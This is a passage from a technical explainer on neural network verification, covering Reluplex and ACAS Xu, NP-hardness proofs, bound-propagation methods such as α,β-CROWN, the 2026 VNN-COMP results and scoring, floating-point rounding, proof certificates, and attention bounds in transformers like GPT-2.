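3. That neuron's weighted sum is still 0, which contradicts its output, so Reluplex raises the weighted sum to 0.5.
4. The weighted sum must equal v, so v becomes 0.5 too.
5. The second neuron's weighted sum must equal −v, so it becomes −0.5. Its output is already 0, as ReLU requires.

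All the conditions now hold, and v = 0.5 answers the query. Reluplex never had to decide in advance which neurons were on.

Repairs can also repeat in a loop, so Reluplex splits on a neuron once it has repaired that neuron five times. In each of the two cases, it tightens the bounds on the other variables, which often leaves other neurons with only one possible state. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10 percent of the neurons fixed the states of all the rest. Reluplex can also undo several splits at once when it finds a contradiction. For example, if the fifth of eight nested splits caused the contradiction, it can undo the last three together.

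Reluplex proved property 1 for 41 of the 45 networks in a total of 110 hours and timed out on the other four. It proved property 3 for all 42 networks in eight hours. Proving property 6, which requires "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away, took 50 hours for a single network. That search made 548,496 splits, far fewer than the 2^300 patterns.

A violated property did not always mean that the network was faulty. Property 2 requires that, under the conditions of property 1, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score. Reluplex found counterexamples for 35 of the 36 networks tested, but Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. The counterexample to property 8 did reveal a fault. The network disagreed with the lookup table, as simulations had also shown, and was to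 be retrained to correct this.

Reluplex's proofs can contain rounding errors because it calculates with rounded numbers instead of exact fractions, which would be at least ten times slower. It measures the accumulated error every 5,000 simplex steps and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks increase confidence in the answers but do not guarantee soundness. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on the method to verify convolutional networks, the usual kind for images.

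### A logical formula inside a network

Katz and colleagues also give a proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Like the proof for binary networks, it turns a SAT formula into a network that has a counterexample exactly when the formula has a solution. This proof uses 3-SAT formulas, in which every clause has three literals.

Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues include in the 2026 competition, uses this construction. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The clause (x1 or not x2 or x3) becomes the neuron

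ReLU(1 − x1 − (1 − x2) − x3).

Each clause neuron returns 1 if all three of its entries are false and 0 otherwise. The first output, y1, is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it equals 1 only if every clause is true.

The inputs of a ReLU network can also be fractions, and this would let the network cheat. If every input is ½, the three entries of any clause add up to 1.5, so every clause neuron returns 0 and y1 is 1, even when the formula has no solution. The other half of the network therefore has to reject fractions. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, give a pair of neurons for each variable that does this:

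ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½).

This sum is the distance of x from ½. For an input between 0 and 1, the distance is ½ only at 0 and 1. With n variables, one can define the second output, y2, as n/2 minus the sum of all these neurons. Then y2 is 0 if every input is 0 or 1, and positive otherwise.

The forbidden outputs are those with y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0. An input produces a forbidden output exactly when it satisfies the formula. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the network has n inputs and one hidden layer of 2n + m neurons, so it is quick to construct.

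The original proof in *Reluplex* had a mistake at exactly this point. It used the neurons

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε),

where ε is a very small number, and required their sum to lie between 0 and ε. Katz and colleagues claimed that only inputs close to 0 or 1 meet this condition. But if x is ½, both neurons return 0, which is allowed. As every clause also accepts ½, the network would have a "solution" for every formula. Sälzer and Lange found the error and repaired the proof.

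Sälzer and Lange also repaired the other half of the proof, which shows that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues had argued that one can guess a counterexample and check it by running the network, but this leaves open whether the counterexample might need an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each neuron is on or off. Once those states are fixed, the remaining problem is linear and can be solved in polynomial time. Their argument also shows that if a counterexample exists, there is one with a manageable number of digits.

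### What hardness means for a trained network

No verifier can be fast on all ReLU networks unless every problem in NP has a fast solution, which few researchers believe. Sälzer and Lange prove that verification stays NP-hard even with one hidden layer and a single output, and even if all weights and biases are limited to zero, one negative value and one positive value.

But the theorem concerns the worst case and does not show which networks are hard to verify. Even the networks built from formulas can be easy. The benchmark has 100 of them, built from formulas with up to 100 variables and 500 clauses, which gives up to 700 hidden neurons. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, solved all 100 in the 2026 competition, with a time limit of about 100 seconds per instance.

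ACAS Xu has an advantage that these networks lack, because it has only five inputs. Each neuron in the first layer switches between on and off along a flat boundary in the five-dimensional space of inputs. Fifty such boundaries divide the space into at most

C(50, 0) + C(50, 1) + … + C(50, 5) = 2,369,936

regions, where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k of 50 neurons. At most 2.4 million of the layer's 2^50 patterns (about 10^15) can therefore occur. Within each region the second layer's weighted sums are linear again, so the same limit applies there. Over six layers this gives at most about 2 × 10^38 patterns instead of 2 × 10^90. That is still far too many to list, but most of the 2^300 cases never existed.

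Verification time depends on the property being checked as well as on the network. Katz and colleagues checked local robustness around five inputs of one ACAS Xu network. For one of these inputs, the proof took 6 seconds at a distance of 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1. A larger distance makes more neurons unstable, meaning that they are on for some allowed inputs and off for others, and only unstable neurons create separate cases to check. Sälzer and Lange's proof is consistent with this, since the problem takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit.

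Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen's Relusplitter, another benchmark in the competition, makes networks harder to verify without changing their outputs. It rewrites them, including some from ACAS Xu, so that they have more unstable neurons.

### Switches for the solver

An optimisation solver can handle ReLU if each neuron gets a switch d, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Let z be the weighted sum, r the output, and l and u the lower and upper bounds on z. For an unstable neuron, l is negative and u is positive. The conditions are

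r ≥ 0,
r ≥ z,
r ≤ u·d,
r ≤ z − l·(1 − d).

If d is 1, the second and fourth conditions leave only r = z. If d is 0, the first and third leave only r = 0. The encoding is called mixed-integer because d must be a whole number while the other variables can be fractions.

The solver first drops the requirement that d be whole, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear one. If this easier problem has no solution, neither does the original, and the property holds. Otherwise the solver sets one of the switches to 0 and to 1 and examines both cases. With fractional switches, the last two conditions together allow any r up to

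u·(z − l)/(u − l).

This is the straight line between the two ends of the ReLU graph. Together with r ≥ 0 and r ≥ z, it bounds a triangle that contains the graph. A smaller range from l to u gives a smaller triangle.

How well the encoding works therefore depends on how tight the bounds are. In their comparison with Gurobi, Katz and colleagues used one very large constant in place of both bounds. If that constant is 1,000, a neuron whose output can never exceed 1 may have an output of about 500 in the easier problem, so solving that problem rules out almost nothing. This probably explains part of Gurobi's poor results. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN still uses a mixed-integer solver on smaller networks, but first computes tight bounds for it.

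### One small network, five bounds

A network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons is enough to compare the main ways of computing bounds. Let

s = x1 + x2,
y = ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1),

with both inputs between 0 and 1. The property is y ≤ 1.5. It holds, because y equals s while s is at most 1 and stays at 1 after that.

Interval arithmetic keeps only the range of each value. Since s lies between 0 and 2, the first neuron returns 0 to 2 and the second returns 0 to 1. Subtracting the second range from the first gives y ≤ 2 − 0 = 2, which leaves the property undecided. This bound is loose because it combines the first neuron's output at s = 2 with the second neuron's output at s ≤ 1, and s can't have both values at once.

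Linear relaxation keeps the connection to s. The first neuron is always on, so it equals s exactly. The second is unstable, because s − 1 can be anything from −1 to 1. For any slope a between 0 and 1,

ReLU(s − 1) ≥ a(s − 1).

If s − 1 is positive, the right-hand side is a fraction of it, and if s − 1 is negative, the right-hand side is at most 0. Replacing the neuron with this line gives

y ≤ s − a(s − 1) = (1 − a)s + a ≤ 2 − a,

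because s is at most 2. With a = 0 this is no better than intervals. With a = 0.5 it gives y ≤ 1.5, which proves the property, and with a = 1 it gives the true maximum of 1.

In a deeper network, the verifier works back from the output layer by layer, replacing each unstable neuron with a line until only the inputs remain. The input ranges then give the bound. For an upper bound, the verifier uses a line below the neuron's graph if the neuron enters with a minus sign, as here, and the line above it, the top edge of the triangle, if the neuron enters with a plus sign. CROWN computes bounds this way.

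Zonotopes, which tools for control loops also use, write the inputs as x1 = 0.5 + 0.5e1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5e2, with e1 and e2 between −1 and 1, so

s = 1 + 0.5e1 + 0.5e2.

The usual zonotope for an unstable neuron places two parallel lines around the ReLU graph and adds a new variable for the gap between them. For the second neuron, this gives

0.25 + 0.25e1 + 0.25e2 + 0.25e3.

Subtracting it from s leaves

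y = 0.75 + 0.25e1 + 0.25e2 − 0.25e3,

which lies between 0 and 1.5. The zonotope just manages to prove the property. Its lower line has slope 0.5, so it gives the same upper bound as a = 0.5.

Star sets can use the whole triangle by adding its edges as linear constraints. If r is the second neuron's output, then r ≥ 0 gives y ≤ s, and r ≥ s − 1 gives y ≤ 1, which is the true maximum. To find this bound, the verifier has to solve a linear optimisation problem, whereas computing the range of a zonotope takes only a few additions.

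| Method | What it uses for the unstable neuron | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Its range | 2 |
| Zonotope | Two parallel lines | 1.5 |
| Linear relaxation | One lower line with slope a | 2 − a |
| Star set | The triangle | 1 |
| Splitting at s = 1 | Its exact value in each case | 1 |

### Alpha and beta

The α in α,β-CROWN stands for the slopes. Each unstable neuron has a slope, and the best slope for one depends on the others. α-CROWN starts with some choice of slopes and improves them step by step using the gradient of the bound, much as training improves weights. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor choice only makes the bound looser.

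If no choice of slopes is enough, the verifier splits on an unstable neuron. In the small network, it splits on the second neuron. When s ≥ 1, that neuron is on and y = s − (s − 1) = 1. When s ≤ 1, it is off and y = s. The verifier must use the condition s ≤ 1 to conclude that y ≤ 1 here, because the input ranges alone allow s to reach 2.

β-CROWN builds this condition into the bound. Since 1 − s cannot be negative in the first case, adding a multiple of it can only raise the right-hand side:

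y ≤ s + β(1 − s), for any β ≥ 0.

For β between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is at most 2 − β. Choosing β = 1 gives y ≤ 1. The verifier adjusts β as it adjusts the slopes, and again a poor choice makes the bound loose but not wrong. The verifier can therefore account for splits without calling a linear optimisation solver for each case.

Branch and bound repeats these two steps until every case is decided. In the worst case it still takes exponential time, as the 2017 case splitting did. But better bounds end more branches early, and bounding a case is mainly matrix multiplication, which a graphics processor (GPU) can do for many cases at once. Reluplex, by contrast, could need millions of simplex steps for a large network, each depending on the one before.

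A verifier can split an input's range instead of a neuron's state. PyRAT splits inputs on small networks and neurons on larger ones, while CORA splits both together. Halving the range of each of the five ACAS Xu inputs once gives 32 smaller problems, compared with 2^784 for a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit.

### From days to seconds

The competition checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six properties on one network each, for a total of 186 instances. Each instance has a limit of 116 seconds, so the whole benchmark fits into six hours. In 2017, Reluplex took about 244 hours to find its 166 answers and timed out on five more instances.

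α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 instances in 2026, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. On one of the harder proofs they took 13, 18 and 13 seconds. CORA solved 184. At least 35 of the 47 counterexamples must concern property 2, since Reluplex had already found that many, so most of the violations don't point to dangerous advice.

Ladner and colleagues' list of running times does not name the properties. But its last six entries are two proofs, two counterexamples and two more proofs, which matches Reluplex's answers for properties 5 to 10 if property 7, on which Reluplex timed out, is false. On that reading, the times compare as follows:

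| Property | What the network should advise | Reluplex, 2017 | Vibecheck, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | "Strong right" if the intruder is near and comes from the left | proved, 5.4 hours | proved, 5.9 s |
| 6 | "Clear of conflict" if the intruder is far away | proved, 50 hours | proved, 8.4 s |
| 7 | No strong turn if vertical separation is large | timed out | violated, 1.5 s |
| 8 | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" if vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left" | violated, 11 hours | violated, 1.3 s |
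| 9 | "Strong left" if the intruder is near, even after "weak right" | proved, 28 hours | proved, 4.8 s |
| 10 | "Clear of conflict" if the intruder is far away (a different network) | proved, 5.5 hours | proved, 4.6 s |

Some of the difference comes from hardware, since Vibecheck ran on a machine with a modern GPU, and some from Reluplex being a proof of concept. But even on a computer ten times as fast, Reluplex would have taken five hours on property 6, down from 50.

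SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool in the competition, searches for counterexamples with an attack, then computes bounds with CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting. Its attack found 38 of the 47 counterexamples, and its bounds proved 54 of the 139 true properties. Good slopes were therefore enough for about two fifths of the proofs, and most of the rest presumably required splitting.

A tool can give a correct answer in this table without proving it. SobolBox samples a network's inputs, searches for the largest and smallest outputs, and returns "proved" if none of the outputs it finds is forbidden. Its developer describes these answers as unsound, because the search can miss the true extremes. On ACAS Xu it returned "proved" 115 times and was right every time, so it lost no points.

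The original ten properties were largely no longer a useful test, so the 2026 competition added harder questions about the same networks. In 2017, Katz and colleagues had also tried to prove global robustness, which requires that any two nearby inputs, anywhere in the input space, give similar outputs. This requires encoding two copies of the network in one problem, which doubles the number of neurons, and they succeeded only on small networks. One of the new benchmarks appears, from its name and format, to compare pairs of ACAS Xu networks with the same structure. α,β-CROWN solved all 50 of its instances, proving 46 and finding counterexamples for four, while PyRAT solved 40 and Vibecheck 38.

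## What verifiers reached in the 2026 competition

ACAS Xu is one of 24 benchmarks in the regular track of the 2026 competition, VNN-COMP. Others include networks that classify photographs, detect malware, help run a power grid or predict when aircraft parts will wear out. The 24 benchmarks contain 3,373 instances, each with a network, a property and a time limit. Ladner and colleagues ran 13 verifiers on them. A smaller extended track added 245 instances.

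### Rules and scores

Each team chose one of three types of rented computer, all at the same price. Ten of the 13 tools ran on a machine with a GPU. Tools earn no extra points for finishing before the time limit, which ranges from under a minute to about 20 minutes on most benchmarks.

Verifiers earn 10 points for each right answer and lose 150 for each wrong one. On each benchmark, the organisers scale the totals so that the best is 100, and they count negative totals as zero. The highest possible overall score is therefore 2,400. Because all benchmarks have equal weight, an instance in the smallest benchmark, which has 12 instances, counts 90 times as much as one in the largest, which has 1,080.

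| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
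| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94 percent of the instances. SuperSimple, the deliberately basic tool, found 85 percent as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27 percent as many proofs. Most of the work in a modern verifier therefore goes into proving properties that hold.

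The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped propose seven of the 24 benchmarks. For two of them, CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet, it removed images that the basic CROWN method could already verify. SuperSimple, which relies mainly on that method, proved nothing on either benchmark, partly because of this selection. Six of the nine organisers who wrote the competition report belong to teams that entered a tool, though the results and scoring scripts are public.

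### A verifier written by an AI agent

Vibecheck finished less than 3 percent behind the winner. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software that an AI writes from a person's descriptions. Vibecheck combines most of the known methods: bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer solving and adjustable slopes. It also has its own branch-and-bound search for GPUs, which the developers describe as "maybe new".

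The same group also entered nnenum, a verifier it has developed since about 2020. Nnenum came eleventh, with 58 wrong answers, but it ran without a GPU and attempted only about half of the benchmarks.

The organisers marked none of Vibecheck's answers as wrong. This is good evidence that the answers were correct, but not a guarantee, because the organisers rarely know the true answer. They count "proved" as correct unless some tool produces a valid counterexample, so a false proof goes unnoticed if every tool misses the counterexample. Vibecheck also made no mistakes on the benchmark built from logical formulas, where the true answers are known because the designer knows which formulas have solutions.

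### Why the number of parameters misleads

The largest network in the competition was among the easier ones to verify, and one of the smallest defeated most of the tools.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | α,β-CROWN solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| MetaRoom, objects seen by a moving camera | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 99 of 100 |
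| TinyImageNet, photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR100, photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers, photographs | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Stability of a quadrotor | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |

VGG-16 is an image classifier from 2014. The properties to be verified allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them. Each neuron in the first layer takes input from a patch of 3 × 3 pixels, so changing one pixel can affect neurons at only nine positions. With 64 neurons at each position, that makes 576 of the layer's 3.2 million neurons. The affected area grows in later layers, but the verifier starts with very little uncertainty.

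α,β-CROWN proved 15 of the 18 properties in 9 to 26 seconds each. The last three, which presumably allow many more pixels to change, took about 18 minutes each. Vibecheck proved one of these three, and no other tool proved any. The result for VGG-16 therefore shows that a verifier can process a network with 138 million parameters, but most of its 18 proofs cover far smaller changes than the usual robustness property.

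The vision transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters and only two or three layers. Each pixel may change by up to 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image, but all the pixels may change at once, and transformers multiply values that all depend on the input. Suppose u lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and v = 2 − u. The product uv is always between 0.99 and 1, but a verifier that uses only the two ranges gets 0.81 to 1.21. Errors like this build up over many products.

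The α,β-CROWN team kept only images on which a strong attack had found no counterexample and simple bounds were not enough for a proof, so the transformers would look easier to verify on a random sample of images.

### What makes a property hard

The difficulty of verifying a network depends heavily on how many of its inputs can vary. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, each between −2 and 2. Dividing each range into 1,000 parts splits the whole input space into a million small squares. Even SobolBox, which only samples inputs and searches for extreme outputs, answered all 32 instances correctly.

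A problem with few inputs can still be hard if the property covers a large region. The quadrotor benchmark tests whether a controller always brings the aircraft back to a stable position. Its network combines the controller, a model of the quadrotor's motion and a function that acts as a measure of energy. The properties require this "energy" to fall at every step, from every state in a ring around the target. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of them, but the time limit averaged 27 seconds, which may have been too short for slower tools.

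Smaller changes are easier to verify. MetaRoom allows camera movements such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, and three tools solved 99 of its 100 instances. A robot's camera moves much further than that, so these proofs are little evidence of the network's reliability in use.

Both the size of the region and the weights affect difficulty through the number of unstable neurons. A network can have more of them without computing anything different. For example, suppose a neuron's weighted sum z is always between 1 and 3. The neuron is always on and returns z. The expression

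2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

also equals z, but both of its neurons are unstable. If the verifier replaces them with straight lines, using a slope of one half for the lower line, it can show only that the result is at most z + 0.5.

The Relusplitter benchmark tests how rewriting a network affects verification. Its 120 instances include original networks and rewritten versions that are harder to verify. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120, PyRAT solved 94 and SuperSimple solved 52. These scores do not measure how much harder the rewriting made the instances, because the rewritten ones have three times the original time limit and the published totals combine them with the originals.

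### Training a network to be verified

Certified training makes later proofs easier. Like ordinary training, it penalises a network for mistakes on individual images, but it also computes bounds on the outputs for all permitted changes to an image and penalises the network if those bounds allow a wrong answer. This tends to reduce the number of unstable neurons, but usually lowers accuracy somewhat.

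Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier left 2,994 of the 60,000 properties undecided, and those alone took 35 days of computing time.

| Network | Allowed change | Accuracy | Correct and proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard width | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
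| CIFAR-10, wide | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, standard width | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, standard width | 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, wide | 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

The first two networks can't be ranked by robustness until a stronger verifier decides more of the properties. If all the undecided properties hold, the standard network is robust on 72.62 percent of the images and the wide one on 74.61 percent. If none hold, the figures are 66.04 and 60.28 percent.

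Verifiers left far fewer properties undecided for the networks trained for changes of 8/255 than for those trained for 2/255, even though the proofs have to cover larger changes. Training for a larger change probably makes more neurons stable, but it also reduced accuracy from about 84 percent to 57. Jia and Rinard's binary networks were also easier to verify but made more mistakes.

Kaulen then chose 60 of these properties for the competition. α,β-CROWN had needed less than 100 seconds for only 24 of them and had timed out on 18. With about six minutes per instance in the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples, as many as α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each found, but it proved no properties.

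### Changes since 2025

Many benchmarks also appeared in the previous competition, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The table gives the number of instances solved in 2025 and 2026.

| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 | 200 | 129 → 160 | 112 → 137 | 86 → 119 |
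| TinyImageNet | 200 | 175 → 177 | 153 → 136 | 103 → 110 |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 125 → 123 | 67 → 63 | 83 → 70 |
| YOLO, object detection | 72 | 61 → 66 | 52 → 64 | 40 → 50 |
| NN4Sys, databases and video streaming | 194 | 194 → 194 | 120 → 121 | 40 → 163 |

These numbers are hard to compare across years because the instances in a benchmark can change even when its name doesn't. VNN-COMP asks proposers to generate instances from a random seed. For example, on a benchmark about wear in aircraft parts, several tools solved all 62 instances in both years, but the number of true properties rose from 39 to 45.

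NeuralSAT's developers list the same version of its code for both years, so its results help to distinguish better tools from easier instances. If that listing is accurate, NeuralSAT's improvement on CIFAR100 came from the new images, and much of α,β-CROWN's may have too. The clearest gain is PyRAT's on NN4Sys, where NeuralSAT's result hardly changed. Part of PyRAT's gain probably came from moving from a computer without a GPU to one with a GPU.

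### Wrong answers

The wrong answers in the score table include false proofs as well as counterexamples that failed the organisers' check, which are only false alarms.

Agate gave 955 wrong answers. Its developer, David Shriver, traces the invalid counterexamples to a bug, introduced just before the deadline, that damaged them while the program was preparing them for submission. α,β-CROWN's single wrong answer must also have been a failed counterexample, because no other tool answered that instance and so nothing could have contradicted a proof.

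NeuralSAT gave 86 of its 94 wrong answers on the sentence-classifier benchmark, and nnenum gave 54 of its 58 on the same benchmark. Neither gave any wrong answers on it in 2025. The most likely reason is a stricter rule in 2026 that rejects a counterexample if its input is even slightly outside the allowed region. NeuralSAT's other eight wrong answers were on SoundnessBench, which contains planted counterexamples to expose false proofs. NeuralSAT would have finished third without its penalties.

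ACT's result on the vision transformers shows a limit of the penalties. ACT returned "proved" for all 200 instances, typically in about a second, while the next best tool managed 123. Yet it proved only 35 of the 200 properties on CIFAR100 and one of the 50 true properties built from logical formulas. ACT received full marks on the transformers because no tool found a counterexample. A program that always printed "proved" would also have received full marks, so the score is not evidence that ACT proved the properties. Its answers may still all be right, since a strong attack had already failed on every image.

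Because of this one result, α,β-CROWN also lost 38.5 points, more than on all other benchmarks combined. No tool found a counterexample on VGG-16, NN4Sys or YOLO either, so the competition could not have detected a false proof on those benchmarks.

### When rounding changes the answer

Sometimes two tools disagree because of rounding, although neither has a bug. For example, a 32-bit number cannot represent 16,777,217, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 leaves it unchanged. Consider the network

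f(x) = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216.

In exact arithmetic, f(1) is 1, but a computer that follows the formula in 32-bit arithmetic returns 0. A mathematically correct proof that f(1) is at least 0.5 would therefore not hold for the program.

The order of the additions matters too. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. Different processors add up a neuron's products in different orders, so the same network can return slightly different outputs on different machines. With ordinary weights, the differences are tiny and affect only properties that hold or fail by a very small margin. However, Szász and colleagues' proof shows that typically small errors are not a guarantee.

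In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples worked on one machine and failed on another. They therefore published two sets of scores, one with no tolerance and one that accepted counterexamples that missed by at most 0.000001. NNV came first on CIFAR100 under the strict rule with 190 proofs, but 19 of them were wrong under the tolerant rule and its score fell to zero. On SoundnessBench, all 18 of CORA's proofs changed from correct to wrong under the tolerant rule.

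The strict rule also produced contradictions. On the 1,080 sentence-classifier properties, α,β-CROWN got credit for 647 counterexamples and SobolBox for 795 proofs. These add up to 1,442 answers, so at least 362 properties counted as both true and false.

The 2026 rule allows a tolerance on a counterexample's output but not on its input. Ladner and colleagues allow no input tolerance because enlarging the allowed region would change the question and could make a true property false. A counterexample whose output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001 earns points without overturning a proof, so opposite answers to the same instance can both earn points. On an extended cruise control benchmark with 50 instances, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and Vibecheck for 17 counterexamples, so at least one instance was credited both ways.

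A fixed tolerance makes the scoring repeatable, but an engineer needs a proof that holds on the machine that will run the network. One way to get such a proof is to prove the property with a margin. If rounding can change an output by at most 0.001, a proof that the exact output stays below 1.499 guarantees that the computed output stays below 1.5. This requires a reliable limit on the rounding error for that machine and order of operations.

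The verifier's own rounding errors can also make its bounds too narrow. It can prevent this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers say that their tool is sound under floating-point arithmetic on CPUs, but they do not claim this for GPUs, which most of the competing tools used.

### Proofs that a second program can check

Users have to trust the verifier's code when it answers "proved", because that answer, unlike a counterexample, comes with nothing they can check. Verifiers could address this by producing proof certificates, as SAT solvers already do. A certificate would record the proof in enough detail for a much simpler program to check every step.

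For the small network used earlier to compare bounds, y = ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), the certificate would list two cases, s ≥ 1 and s ≤ 1. In both cases y is at most 1, so it cannot reach the forbidden values above 1.5.

The checker confirms that the two cases cover every allowed input and that each ends in a contradiction. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the cases. For a larger network, the certificate gives a multiplier for each inequality in a case. The checker multiplies each inequality by its multiplier, adds the results and confirms that the sum is impossible, such as 0 ≥ 1.

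A verifier based on bounds already computes most of what it needs to produce a certificate. α,β-CROWN may spend a long time adjusting its slopes and β values, but a certificate could record just the final ones, and the checker would compute each bound only once.

The main difficulty is the number of cases. Reluplex split the problem 548,496 times to prove property 6 of ACAS Xu, which gives roughly as many cases at the end. With 300 neurons and four inequalities per neuron in each case, a certificate could contain about 660 million multipliers, or 5 GB of data before compression. The checker would also have to avoid its own rounding errors, and computing with exact fractions is much slower than ordinary computer arithmetic. Better bounds also make certificates smaller, because they leave fewer cases to record.

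Ladner and colleagues list mandatory certificates as a longer-term goal, as the organisers did in 2025. Certificates would settle doubts like the one about ACT without waiting for another tool to find a counterexample. They would also make it less important whether a person or an AI agent wrote the verifier, as long as the checker is small enough for people to inspect or to prove correct, as Yang and colleagues did with theirs for binary networks. A certificate about exact numbers would not solve the rounding problem unless it also included the rounding error or a margin large enough to cover it.

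## Language models: single layers, automata and output trees

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters in its smallest version, slightly fewer than the image classifier VGG-16. Researchers have proved much less about GPT-2 than about VGG-16. A language model takes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so inputs and outputs vary in length.

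This makes even the set X of allowed inputs hard to handle. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^47 texts of ten tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that, in the worst case, a verifier that can only run the model would have to try all of them. A proof therefore needs a compact description of X, such as a region around one text.

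### Why attention is hard to bound

GPT-2 is a transformer that represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers and updates these vectors in 12 blocks. Each block first applies attention, which moves information between tokens, and then a small feed-forward network, the MLP, which processes each token separately.

Attention computes a query q, a key k and a value v from each token's vector. In its simplest form, the result for token n is

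h_n = (w_1·v_1 + … + w_n·v_n) / (w_1 + … + w_n), with w_i = e^(q_n · k_i).

This is an average of the values so far, in which a token counts for more if its key matches the query.

Each step of this formula loosens the bounds. The score q_n · k_i is a product of two quantities that both depend on the input, which also causes trouble in vision transformers. The exponential then widens the range, so that a score between −1 and 1 gives a weight between 0.37 and 2.72. Finally, the division turns the weights into shares that add up to 1, but bounding each share separately ignores this constraint.

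For example, suppose three tokens have attention shares of 0.45 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.4. The shares must add up to 1, so if the first is at least 0.45 and the third at least 0.2, the second is at most 0.35. The first token therefore always gets more attention than the second, although the ranges alone would allow 0.45 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

The first verification method for transformers, presented in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020), replaces the products with linear bounds. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead use polynomial zonotopes with added constraints to keep the products in the scores exact, along with the condition that the shares add up to 1. Among other things, they check whether the same token still gets the most attention when every number in every token's starting vector may change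 slightly. The table compares how often they certified this, or an unchanged output, with how often attacks failed to find a change.

| What must stay the same | Allowed change | Certified | No change found by attacks | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most-attended token, GPT-2, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | about 5 s |
| Most-attended token, GPT-2, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | about 22 s |
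| Most-attended token, GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | about 2,700 s |
| Output of BERT-tiny, a small sentence classifier | 0.002 | 95% | 98% | 0.7 s |
| GPT-2's next token, among the 20 likeliest | 0.002 | 90% | 90% | about 18 s |

The CROWN bounds certified only 0.2 percent in GPT-2's second layer. Zhang and colleagues' own rate fell from 45 of 50 texts to 20 when they included the whole vocabulary in the last test.

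The allowed changes are too small to turn one word into another. By the paper's calculation, a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest other token. The guarantees therefore cover vectors that no other text produces.

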